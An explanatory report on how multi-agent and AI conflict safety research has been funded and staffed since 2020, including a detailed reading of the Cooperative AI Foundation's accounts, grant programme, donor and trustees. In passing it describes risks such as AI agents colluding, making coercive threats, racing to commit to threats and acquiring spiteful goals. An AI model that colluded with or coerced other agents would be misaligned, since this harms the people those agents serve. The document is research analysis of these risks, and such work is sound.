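# Funding and staffing of multi-agent and AI conflict safety research since 2020

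## What the research covers and why it was called neglected around 2020

Multi-agent safety is research on harms that arise from interactions among several AI systems, including harms that occur when each system behaves acceptably on its own. It is a small part of AI safety, most of which is about making a single AI system do what its developers or users intend. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at several universities, the AI company DeepMind and a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that AI safety had concentrated on single systems and neglected interactions among them. The field then gained funding and staff. Whether it was neglected at the time, and how neglected it still is, depends heavily on which research one counts as part of it.

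### Harm without a faulty agent

Suppose two companies want the same delivery slot at a port, and each sends an AI agent to settle who gets it. Both agents are honest, obey the law and do what their owners ask. Each can give way or hold firm. The table lists company A's payoff first and company B's second.

| | B's agent gives way | B's agent holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent gives way | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
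| A's agent holds firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

This is the game of Chicken, with the payoffs used in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Suppose B's agent holds firm with probability q. The expected payoff for A's agent is then −q if it gives way and (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, if it holds firm. These are equal when q is 1/10. So if both agents hold firm one time in ten, at random, neither can do better for its owner by changing its behaviour. Both will hold firm in one dispute out of a hundred and lose 10 each. If two fleets of these agents met ten thousand times a day, this would happen about a hundred times a day, and an engineer who inspected only one of the fleets would find no fault in it.

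The problem gets worse if the agents can bind themselves in advance. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other one to swerve, so each driver has a reason to do it first. Clifton describes a similar danger of "commitment races" among AI systems, in which each side hurries to commit itself to a threat, and conflict is certain if both commit before either notices that the other has.

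AI conflict research is the part of multi-agent safety that deals with threats, failed bargaining, spite and war-like outcomes between powerful AI systems or their owners. It starts from an old puzzle in political science, which is why two rational sides sometimes fight even though war is costly and both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Clifton adopts three standard explanations from the political scientist James Fearon. The two sides may be unable to make credible promises, they may have private information about their strength and reasons to misstate it, or the thing they want may be impossible to divide.

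An example that Clifton borrows from another political scientist, Robert Powell, largely rules out indivisibility as an explanation for war. Two countries each value a territory at d. One would win a war with probability p, and each would lose c in the fighting whoever won, so war is worth pd − c to that country and (1 − p)d − c to the other. If both trust a war simulator, they can instead award the whole territory to the winner of one simulated war, which is worth pd and (1 − p)d because neither loses c. With invented values of 100 for d, 0.6 for p and 15 for c, the real war is worth 45 and 25, and the simulated one 60 and 40. This is a simple case of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. The label applies only if the countries would otherwise have fought, because a country that could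 have frightened its rival into surrendering the whole territory does worse by accepting the simulation.

That leaves promises and private information, where Clifton expects AI to change the problem. AI systems may become able to make commitments that others can check, to modify themselves or build successors, and to model one another closely. It isn't clear whether these abilities would help. If each side can inspect the other, it can spot a dangerous commitment early. But being inspected also gives each side a reason to make such a commitment, because it can only make the other side back down if that side knows about it.

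Some funders of this work are particularly worried about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. In *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk said they thought that some of the largest s-risks came from agents causing suffering deliberately, and that making powerful AI systems more cooperative was among the most promising ways to prevent it. They added that anyone who wants to shape the long-run future has reason to value more cooperative systems, whether or not s-risks are their main concern.

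Cooperative AI is a related but broader field that aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and to help people cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes work that has little to do with safety, such as translation software that helps two people strike a deal. The paper focuses mainly on mixed-motive settings, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. Parties have no need to bargain if their interests agree completely, and nothing to cooperate about if they clash completely.

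Cooperative AI and AI conflict research overlap, but funding for one doesn't necessarily support the other. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skill can help a group exclude outsiders, and that some of the abilities it depends on are close to those used for coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, says that an agent that can bind itself to honour an agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat. For that reason, it says it prefers research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or coercion.

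### Three circles, and how to count the money

Definitions alone don't settle which grants count as safety research, because a university group that trains several agents in one simulated world might be studying extortion or trying to win a video game, using the same equipment and often the same staff. The possible scopes of the field can be pictured as three nested circles.

| Circle | What it holds | Examples |
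|---|---|---|
| (a) Inner | Work on conflict and cooperation among advanced AI systems | Theory of threats and commitments between AI agents; safe Pareto improvements; cooperation in mixed-motive settings, with advanced AI in view |
| (b) Middle | Safety of interacting AI agents in general | Monitoring large populations of agents; detecting collusion; tracing a failure through a chain of agents |
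| (c) Outer | General multi-agent machine learning and agent security | Game-playing agents; robot teams; protecting an AI assistant from malicious instructions on a web page |

A project belongs in the innermost circle whose description fits its stated aim. This rule applies to each funded project rather than to the whole laboratory, so if one student in a laboratory works on bargaining, the laboratory's entire budget doesn't count toward the inner circle.

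The middle circle has grown in importance because of how companies now use AI. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 request for proposals (RFP) from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes most current multi-agent systems as teams of agents under one actor, or "principal". The foundation and its partners, which include Google DeepMind and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, are more concerned with multi-principal systems, in which agents act for different people or organisations. They argue that focusing on the safety of individual models is not enough for these systems, and cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). According to the RFP, that paper covers collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics, emergent agency and new security weaknesses. Only some of this is AI conflict research. Funding for work on these risks therefore belongs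 in the middle circle, but may not support any study of threats and war.

Money for research also comes in three forms that are easy to confuse. A commitment is money that a donor has promised. An award is money that a funder has granted to a named recipient. Expenditure is money that appears as a cost in somebody's accounts. Suppose a donor promises a foundation $10 million, the foundation awards a university $400,000 of it, and the university spends $150,000 in the first year. These figures describe the same money at different stages, so their sum, $10.55 million, counts some of it more than once.

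The stages can be far apart in both time and amount. A promise may take ten years to pay out. An award may also end up smaller than planned. Under its 2026 call, for example, Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants and does not guarantee the later years. Expenditure is the best evidence that research took place, but it comes last and includes rent and payroll administration as well as research.

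Regranting, the practice of passing a donor's money on to further recipients, also makes the same money appear in several organisations' records. If a fund gives a charity $2 million and the charity passes $1.5 million of it to a laboratory, their grant records together show $3.5 million in awards, although the fund gave only $2 million. An accurate total counts the money once, at its final recipient, with $1.5 million at the laboratory and $500,000 at the charity.

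Staff pages list part-time advisers next to full-time researchers, so full-time equivalents (FTEs) measure staffing better than headcounts. One FTE is a year of full-time work, so two researchers who each spend half their year on AI conflict count as one FTE.

### What "neglected" means

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. Donors care about it because the first researchers in a field tend to take the easiest and most valuable questions, leaving harder or less valuable ones for later researchers.

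The simplest way to write that down is to let benefit grow with the logarithm of spending. If B is the benefit, I the importance of the problem and S the amount that everybody spends on it in a year, then

B = I × ln(S).

Each doubling of spending then buys the same additional benefit, whether it is the doubling from $1 million to $2 million or the one from $100 million to $200 million. The value of one further dollar is the slope of this curve, and since the slope of ln(S) is 1/S, that value is

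I / S,

importance divided by current spending. The formula has obvious faults. It breaks down when spending is zero, and it treats all problems as equally tractable, when some may yield nothing however much anyone spends. It also assumes smooth returns in a field where one good idea might matter more than the next fifty grants. It is still a useful discipline, because it forces anyone who calls a field neglected to name two quantities.

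Here it is with invented numbers. Importance is in arbitrary units, and the last column gives the benefit of further money at the margin.

| Case | Importance | Yearly spending | Benefit per further $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-system safety, first year | 1,000 | $100 million | 10 |
| Multi-agent safety, first year | 200 | $2 million | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety six years later, importance unchanged | 200 | $20 million | 10 |
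| Multi-agent safety six years later, importance up tenfold | 2,000 | $20 million | 100 |

In the third row, a tenfold rise in spending has ended the field's advantage over single-system safety. In the fourth row, the same rise has left that advantage unchanged because the problem grew as fast as the budget. Importance could well grow that fast if, for instance, companies gave AI agents more and more bargaining to do on their behalf. Rising grants therefore can't show by themselves that the field has become less neglected. A small budget can't show that a field is neglected either, because the problem may also be small.

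Not everybody uses "neglected" in this sense. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether somebody else is likely to do the proposed work anyway, so a topic with no funding today would not count as neglected if companies were about to spend heavily on it. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch used a third meaning, which was how much technical progress an area has made compared with how much it needs. By that definition, a heavily funded area could remain neglected for decades if its problems were hard enough.

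### What the claims of 2020 and 2021 rested on

Clifton's agenda, released through the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, makes a rather modest claim of neglect. It covers "cooperation failures" among actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas, and Clifton calls preventing them a critical component of making AI safe. Much of the existing long-term safety research dealt with scenarios about powerful agent-like systems. Clifton pointed out that cooperation failures could also happen among people using narrow but powerful AI tools, so research only on agent-like systems would leave some of them out. Clifton writes of "unexplored avenues" and at least one "little-discussed" proposal, and supports this judgement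 with a long list of open questions but gives no count of papers or people.

In June, Critch and Krueger (2020) claimed more directly, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had focused on single/single delegation, in which one person or institution hands a task to one AI system. The paper sorts AI safety problems by the number of people and then the number of AI systems involved, so multi/multi delegation is many people handing tasks to many systems.

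Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would have only one powerful AI system, controlled by one party, for long. They call this view the multiplicity thesis. Once somebody has a powerful AI system that follows instructions, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it.

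Critch and Krueger considered both sides of whether anyone needs to prepare for it in advance. An optimist can point out that people have coordinated over dangerous technology before without a technical theory of how to do it, as when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms belonging to competing firms helped to cause one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Critch and Krueger did not claim to know which view was right, but argued that it was wise to do the technical thinking beforehand as a precaution.

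Their evidence for the concentration on single systems was a review of five earlier research agendas, published between 2014 and 2018. They found that four of the five did not directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. The exception was a 2015 agenda by Stuart Russell and colleagues, whose section on law and ethics could be read as touching on the subject. The review is some evidence, but for a slightly different claim, because they checked for multiple stakeholders rather than multiple AI systems. An agenda could cover either one at length and leave out the other. The agendas were also plans by people already concerned with safety, so they show what that community thought important but very little about what funders were paying for elsewhere.

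Critch and Krueger also declined to rank their 29 research directions. Twelve of these concern one person and one AI system, and only four concern many people and many AI systems.

In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten existing research areas on how helpful they are in preventing human extinction or something comparably bad. It also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. All scores in the table are out of ten. "Zero/multi" means several AI systems and no human.

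| Research area | People/AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (coping with unfamiliar conditions) | zero/single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is) | zero/single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents by trial and reward) | zero/multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
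| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | single/single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | single/single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning legible to people) | single/single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | multi/single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | multi/single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
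| Accountability | multi/multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls these scores "entirely subjective" and says they reflect essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement. They have no repeatable method behind them. Critch expected neglect to fall in every area, from an average of 6.5 in 2015 to 4.6 in 2020 and 2.8 in 2030. The area with "multi-agent" in its name, which a newcomer would assume is the central one, gets a middling neglect score for 2020 and a zero for 2030.

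Critch gave the zero because multi-agent reinforcement learning had already "picked up a lot" and would keep growing, since interaction with other agents is a good way to train AI systems. The mark for helpfulness was low because Critch thought companies would mostly use the research to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might themselves endanger people. Critch made an exception for work on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their goals compete, but thought even that might teach machines to cooperate at the expense of humans. The table has no row for AI conflict, so the post can't be cited as proof that AI conflict research was neglected. Critch does argue in it that progress on aligning single systems with single users will not be enough for safety.

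The best objection to that argument came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the comments. Christiano argued that if each AI system reliably served its user, there were already ways to handle many users. Firms and governments could use aligned AI as organisations, and AI systems that represented individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Christiano asked which of the remaining risks called for technical research rather than better institutions. Critch replied that making everybody more powerful does not automatically make a society healthier, and may hasten its destruction. In Critch's view, an AI system has to fit into society, by being transparent and visibly fair, as well as serve its owner. Critch assigned the largest share of the probability of catastrophe to problems other than individual systems with the wrong goals.

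Another commenter, Sammy Martin, asked why anyone should stake everything on single-system alignment when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano replied that he was puzzled why Critch rated the alternative so much more important *before* considering neglect. They disagreed about I in the formula, so a better estimate of S would not have settled the matter. Much of the later argument over funding is also about importance. Someone who thinks ordinary institutions will cope can accept every figure about how little money the field gets and still see no reason to give it more.

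In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues suspected that their field had spent too much of its effort on games of pure conflict such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Seven of the eight worked at DeepMind. Such games are convenient to study because the best strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is well defined, computable and safe against any opponent. But they are unusual, and on this point Dafoe and colleagues supplied the only real count in the case for neglect. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games when each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority of those games contain some common interest.

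To test the suspicion, they used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. They then looked at how often papers in different disciplines cited each group. Around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent papers.

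The difference is large, and the conclusion that mixed-motive settings were underexplored in reinforcement learning is plausible. But the authors call the keyword method a rough proxy, and even in machine learning at least 85 per cent of the multi-agent citations went to something other than pure conflict. The count also measures academic attention within AI, not safety research. A field could correct the imbalance completely by studying friendly team games, without anyone studying threats between powerful systems.

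They also made an argument about timing, which doesn't depend on any count. Cooperation depends on conventions, precedents and institutions that already exist. If companies deploy AI systems widely before anyone has worked out good ones, the world may get stuck with bad ones. This would be a reason to fund the work early, while the problem still looks minor.

Three of the eight joined Dafoe and two new co-authors for a comment in the journal *Nature* in May 2021, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) gives its central claim, that researchers who work on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence by accident. This is neglect in the foundation's sense, a prediction that nobody will do the work unless somebody sets out to do it. The comment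 also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, backed by a $15 million commitment. The prediction was hard to check in 2021 but is easier to check now, at least in principle, by looking at what AI companies and ordinary academic funders have since paid for without prompting from donors.

Nearly everyone who called these problems neglected also worked on them, so the claims began as advocacy by insiders. This is normal for a new field, since outsiders seldom know enough to notice a gap.

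### The large field next door

The advocates who called this research neglected knew that academics had been studying multiple agents for decades. Dafoe and colleagues trace the research from computer simulations in the 1970s and 1980s, through work on auctions, negotiation and disaster response in the 1990s, to a literature that they say had "exploded" over the previous twenty years. That literature already covered norms, institutions, social choice and strategic interaction. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus had argued for studying mixed-motive cooperation as early as 1997. Clifton concedes that multi-agent AI "is not a new field of study" and cites five machine learning papers on cooperation from 2017 and 2018 alone.

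The advocates answered that the existing research was about other questions. Dafoe and colleagues distinguished the "vertical" coordination studied in alignment research, between a human in charge and a machine that ought to obey, from the "horizontal" coordination studied in cooperative AI, among several parties whose wishes all count. They thought alignment research gave too little attention to bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment. Multi-agent research did cover those topics, but they thought too much of it was tied to zero-sum games and too little was connected to the social sciences. Clifton argued that theories built for humans assume human limits, whereas AI systems might be able to show each other their source code and rewrite their own motives.

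How well this answer works depends on how useful the old research is for the new problem. The formula can include this by counting the inner circle's spending plus some fraction w of the outer circle's. The earlier invented example had an importance of 200 and $2 million of dedicated spending, and this one adds $500 million of general multi-agent research.

| Usefulness of outer-circle research (w) | Effective spending | Benefit per further $1 million |
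|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | 100 |
| 0.01 | $7 million | about 29 |
| 0.1 | $52 million | about 4 |

If the general research contributes nothing, multi-agent safety is ten times as good a use of money as single-system safety, which stood at 10. If a tenth of it carries over, multi-agent safety is the worse use of money. Nobody has measured w, the share that carries over, and it surely differs by topic. Research on how robot teams share tasks is probably somewhat useful for preventing accidents among delivery drones and almost useless for understanding extortion between two superhuman negotiators. So the advocates' answer is strongest for AI conflict research and weakest for the everyday reliability of interacting agents, where academics already had relevant methods and customers will complain to companies about failures.

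In Critch's view of multi-agent reinforcement learning, w can be negative for some of the research, which goes further than the table. If larger and more capable groups of agents make the world more dangerous, growth in the outer circle increases the need for safety work.

By 2026 the funders had built the objection into their rules. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* accepts that market forces will deal with some multi-agent problems but expects others to "fall through the gaps". Its organisers ask of every proposal whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, so applicants now have to make the case for each project that Clifton, Critch and Dafoe made for the whole field.

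## The Cooperative AI Foundation's accounts

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a donor's promise of $15 million, which it announced in May 2021. The donor pays in instalments, and the foundation spends them. On its website, the foundation calls this money a "philanthropic endowment", but it has no endowment in the usual sense of a sum that a charity invests and keeps so that it can live on the returns. The Charity Commission's *Financial history*, the regulator's yearly summary of the foundation's finances, shows endowment income of £0 for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

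The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* says that the foundation holds its reserves in cash and doesn't use interest-bearing accounts. At 4 per cent interest, the £3.6 million it had in the bank at the start of 2024 would have earned about £144,000 that year, nearly as much as the foundation had just granted to the University of Bonn.

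### From $15 million to $11.4 million

The donor has had three names. It began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation credited its $15 million to the Center for Emerging Risk Research in 2021 and now credits the same $15 million to Macroscopic. All three names in lists of funders therefore refer to one organisation and one pledge.

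The accounts cite a smaller sum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* describes that year's £1,948,409 as an instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. The next year's report describes $3.0 million as an instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic. These are the same commitment in two currencies, since £8.95 million is $11.4 million at the end-of-2023 rate of about $1.27 to the pound. The trustees don't say which four years it covers or what became of the other $3.6 million.

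Some of the money went out before the UK charity was operating. The foundation had trustees from 30 June 2021 but registered as a charity only on 12 December 2022, according to Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, which is based on the official register. The "2022" column in its accounts starts on 1 July of that year. By then the foundation had promised two grants, according to its *Announcements*: $500,000 for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, to which the donor separately promised $3 million, and $200,000 for a researcher at Oxford.

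The Oxford grant doesn't appear in the accounts, so the foundation probably paid it before July 2022. The 2023 accounts include £308,855 (about $393,000) for Carnegie Mellon, but the foundation's public list of grants has only one award to the university, the $500,000 from 2021. Most likely, the laboratory received about $107,000 early on and the foundation recorded the rest in 2023. If so, about a sixth of the £1.81 million that the trustees reported as new grant approvals in 2023 came from the 2021 award.

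If the four years are 2023 to 2026 and the income for late 2022 came from the same donor, the $15 million divides as follows, with pounds converted at $1.20 for 2022 and $1.24 for 2023.

| Part of the $15 million | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Grants paid before July 2022 | $0.3 million |
| Balance in hand on 1 July 2022 | $0.15 million |
| Income for July to December 2022 | $2.9 million |
| Instalment for 2023 | $2.4 million |
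| Instalment for 2024 | $3.0 million |
| Instalments still to come in 2025 and 2026 | $6.0 million |

The parts add up to $14.75 million, and the first year's running costs could easily explain the missing $250,000. On this reading, the $11.4 million is what remained of the $15 million at the start of 2023. If the four years ran from 2022 to 2025 instead, only about $3.1 million was still to come at the end of 2024, and roughly another $3.1 million of the original promise is unaccounted for. The years 2023 to 2026 fit much better, although only the foundation or its donor could confirm them. On either reading, a list that shows both $15 million and $11.4 million for this foundation counts most of the money twice.

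### Received, spent and still in the bank

| | 2022 (July to December) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2,423,943 | £1,970,726 | £2,368,177 |
| Expenditure | £91,509 | £2,345,257 | £1,731,887 |
| Grants (part of expenditure) | £12,750 | £1,811,577 | £1,028,238 |
| Staff costs (part of expenditure) | £41,197 | £165,473 | £381,545 |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Reserves at year end | £2,459,138 | £2,084,607 | £2,720,897 |
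| Cash at year end | £201,436 | £3,605,905 | £3,964,133 |

The foundation had £126,704 when these accounts began. Over the next two and a half years it recorded £6.76 million of income and £4.17 million of expenditure, which left £2.72 million. The donor contributed about $8.3 million over that period. The trustees aim to hold at least three months of operating costs, or about £150,000, so the reserves were 18 times the minimum. Without more money from the donor, the reserves would have covered another year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate. The Charity Commission's figures end with 2024, so they don't show whether the foundation drew down its reserves in 2025.

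The foundation records the whole of an unconditional grant as expenditure in the year it makes the offer, even if it will pay the university over three years. Grants promised but not yet paid probably explain why it held £3.96 million in cash at the end of 2024 but only £2.72 million in reserves. It owed £1.29 million, nearly all of it listed as "accruals and deferred income".

The cash that the foundation paid to researchers, staff and suppliers more than doubled in 2024, although its recorded expenditure fell by 26 per cent. In 2023 it recorded expenditure of £2.35 million, but the amount it owed rose by £1.53 million, so it paid out only about £0.8 million. In 2024 the amount it owed fell by £0.25 million, so it paid out about £2.0 million. These estimates assume that the debts were unpaid grants and bills. The amount owed could also include donations that arrived early, in which case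 the payments in 2023 were larger.

The regulator's summary can also mislead in other ways. It doesn't show that the 2022 figures cover only half a year, so the jump from £91,509 to £2.35 million looks even steeper than it was. It has a line for grants to institutions but none for grants to individuals, so it omits £278,142 for PhD fellowships and makes grants appear to fall from £1.80 million in 2023 to £0.75 million in 2024. The public list of grants doesn't always match the accounts. The list gives $123,682 for a project at Cornell University, whereas the accounts give £194,277, exactly twice as much at the exchange rate the foundation used for its other American grants. The list may show half of the award, or the foundation may have cut it later.

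Staff costs more than doubled in 2024, while the average number of employees rose only from five to six. This was partly because the managing director started in November 2023, so 2024 was the first full year of that salary. The foundation also hired two people during 2024. The accounts count people rather than full-time equivalents, and the cost per employee rose from about £33,000 in 2023 to about £64,000 in 2024, which suggests that several of the five employees in 2023 worked part-time or for part of the year. By 2026 the website listed eleven staff, including three research analysts.

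Grants made up 77 per cent of expenditure in 2023 and 59 per cent in 2024. Part of the rest paid for research by the foundation's own employees, who in 2024 did much of the work on the report on multi-agent risks that later funders have cited. A further £249,931 went on events in 2024, including a summer school for 46 people, most of them at or near the start of a PhD, and a retreat for 38 participants, aimed at senior researchers. Most of the evidence that the events worked comes from surveys of attendees. In the summer school's survey, 74 per cent said that it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in the field. Tilli (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that it was too early to judge the long-term effects of many of the grants, because the projects had not finished.

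Not all of the £4.17 million went to AI conflict research, either. The Carnegie Mellon laboratory, which studies how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems, is central to the field. But $233,264 went to a Harvard project on aligning an AI system with a group of people rather than one person, which can involve just one AI system. Another $500,000 went to Stanford for research on how people judge whether an agent has helped or hindered another. Both projects fit the foundation's charitable purpose, but neither is about threats or war.

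### Three grants from 350 applications

In 2024 the foundation tried to give away more money through an open call with four deadlines between January and October. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year. It received a little over 350 applications, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked the applicants behind two more, worth about £170,000, to revise their proposals. The success rate was 0.9 per cent, or 1.4 per cent if both revisions succeeded.

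The three were probably the projects at Michigan, Washington and Harvard that appear in the accounts for 2024. They total $854,705, or £657,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The accounts list them as £678,818 because the foundation used different exchange rates there. The rest of the £1.03 million in grants for 2024 went mainly to PhD fellowships and two programmes for early-career researchers, so the acceptance rate for research projects doesn't describe all of the foundation's grantmaking.

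The foundation published its own diagnosis that December in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. The document is candid for a funder, and it offers several explanations with different implications.

Most of the rejected proposals were turned down for poor fit. A large majority of all proposals were outside the scope of the call, and many of the rest did not match the foundation's priorities. If the large majority was 80 per cent, 70 relevant proposals would remain, and the acceptance rate among them would be 4 per cent if three were accepted or 7 per cent if five were. Both rates are low, but much less surprising than 0.9 per cent. The foundation blamed itself for much of the mismatch. It had deliberately described the scope as loosely as it could, and it concluded that it had failed to explain what cooperative AI was and which work it wanted.

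But poor fit can't explain why the foundation used less than half of its budget for these grants. Three hundred irrelevant applications waste reviewers' time, but they don't make the relevant ones any worse. The foundation must also have received too few good proposals or turned down some that deserved funding.

The foundation funded none of the proposals as first submitted. One of the three winners had been revised, and the other two received money on conditions based on the reviewers' comments. This suggests a high bar, but also a pool of proposals that needed work. Several applicants whose ideas had looked promising received feedback and encouragement but never reapplied. Some may have found money elsewhere or lost patience, and the review process gave them reasons to. Outside researchers, most of them volunteers with other priorities, made the final recommendations to the trustees. The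 committee's members changed between rounds, so nobody could learn much from earlier decisions. From the third round, the foundation added a second committee stage, and each stage delayed decisions by about a week.

A delay of a couple of weeks seems too short to explain a shortfall of more than half. In 2023, before the open call, the foundation set a target of $1.18 million in grants and approved about $2.3 million, including the probable leftover from Carnegie Mellon. So it could find projects it liked without an open call. It may have already funded most of the groups it knew, so that the open call reached mainly people who did not work on the subject, or the old process may have been less strict. The accounts don't show which, but both explanations fit a field with few established researchers better than one with hundreds of good projects waiting for money.

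The case for neglect divides the field's importance by its spending, which assumes that a donated dollar soon becomes a dollar of research. In 2024 another $1 million for this foundation would most likely have sat in a bank account that paid no interest, because the foundation lacked researchers with suitable proposals and people qualified to judge them. Earlier neglect may have caused the shortage of researchers, since few people train for a field that offers no jobs. In that case, fellowships, summer schools and new laboratories would do more good than a larger budget for research grants, at least for several years.

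### What changed in 2025

The foundation redesigned the programme to address the problems it had identified. Applicants now had to choose from a list of specific research areas, two of which were particularly high priorities. Both concerned understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do, and are inclined to do, in situations that call for cooperation. Applicants would first submit a short pre-proposal. Only those with the best pre-proposals would write a full proposal, which they could revise in response to reviewers before the final decision. Staff took over the final recommendations, while outside advisers reviewed the shortlist and could record their own views. The foundation also cut the number of funding rounds from four a year to two. A new track offered early-career researchers up to £100,000 for projects of up to twelve months.

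The foundation also decided to reject applicants faster, even though it couldn't find enough projects to fund. It expected to save around 40 per cent of the effort it put into the early stages, but to lose a few good ideas. It argued that reviewers could use the time to improve the strongest proposals, and that they seldom overlook an exceptional one. The first claim is plausible, since every 2024 winner had needed changes. The second is hard to check, because nobody follows up the projects that a funder rejects at first glance.

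The number of grants went up. In July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a list of five recent awards and said it had made four more that year. One of the five is the Harvard project that it had almost certainly counted in 2024. The other four total about £270,000, an average of around £67,000, which is less than a third of the 2024 average. At least one of these four, an Uppsala University study of how to measure the ability of AI systems to coerce others, came from the new early-career track. Another grant, of £74,344, supports work at the Center on Long-Term Risk on how AI agents might acquire goals such as spite. These two projects are AI conflict research in the strict sense and together cost about £124,000.

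It isn't clear that the redesign caused the increase. One or two of these awards may have been the revised proposals left over from 2024, and the foundation hasn't given the number of applications for 2025, so a new acceptance rate can't be calculated. The foundation also seems not to have kept to the two rounds a year it promised. The first deadline was 18 January 2025, after which it closed applications and told researchers to watch for future opportunities (*Research Grants 2025*). The next research call listed on its *Blog* is the joint call of June 2026, worth up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

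### Trustees and the donor

An instalment from Macroscopic made up 99 per cent of the foundation's income in 2023 and nearly all of it in 2024. The rest came mostly from events. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, so an instalment of $3 million is about a tenth of a year's giving. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, the donor says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. It also supports work on animal welfare, the welfare of AI systems and the danger from malevolent leaders. Macroscopic can plainly afford to keep funding the foundation, but the danger for the foundation is that it might come to prefer funding something else.

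The donor's ability to pay has looked least certain after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the donor and was one of the foundation's original trustees, had also been FTX's chief of staff. CryptoPotato, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that most of the donor's wealth came from FTX's own digital tokens, which Donnelly had bought early at a low price and then transferred to it. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* adds that the donor was trying to recover more money from a frozen account on the exchange. The donor's assets had been around $200 million in July 2022. At the end of December 2022, the foundation was still waiting for £2.26 million of its £2.42 million income for the half-year. The money arrived in 2023, but without it the foundation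 would have had only about £200,000 to spend.

The accounts for 2023 and 2024 don't disclose that Donnelly, a trustee, had helped to found the organisation that supplied almost all of the charity's income. The trustees state in both years' accounts that the charity entered into no related party transactions, meaning dealings with people or bodies closely connected to those who run it. That may well be correct, but it depends on how much control Donnelly had over the donor in those years, which the accounts don't describe.

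Donnelly resigned on 6 June 2025, and Jesse Clifton joined the board the same day. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda on cooperation failures, is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, so the donor still has a link to the board. Macroscopic has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk directly, and the foundation's £74,344 grant to the Center was probably also Macroscopic's money.

The foundation's ties to AI companies go back to its first board, which included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The charity's sole major donor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, of $124 million and $580 million, according to the EA Forum. For several years, the board therefore included both the head of a company in which the donor had a stake and a co-founder of the donor. Amodei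 resigned on 1 March 2025.

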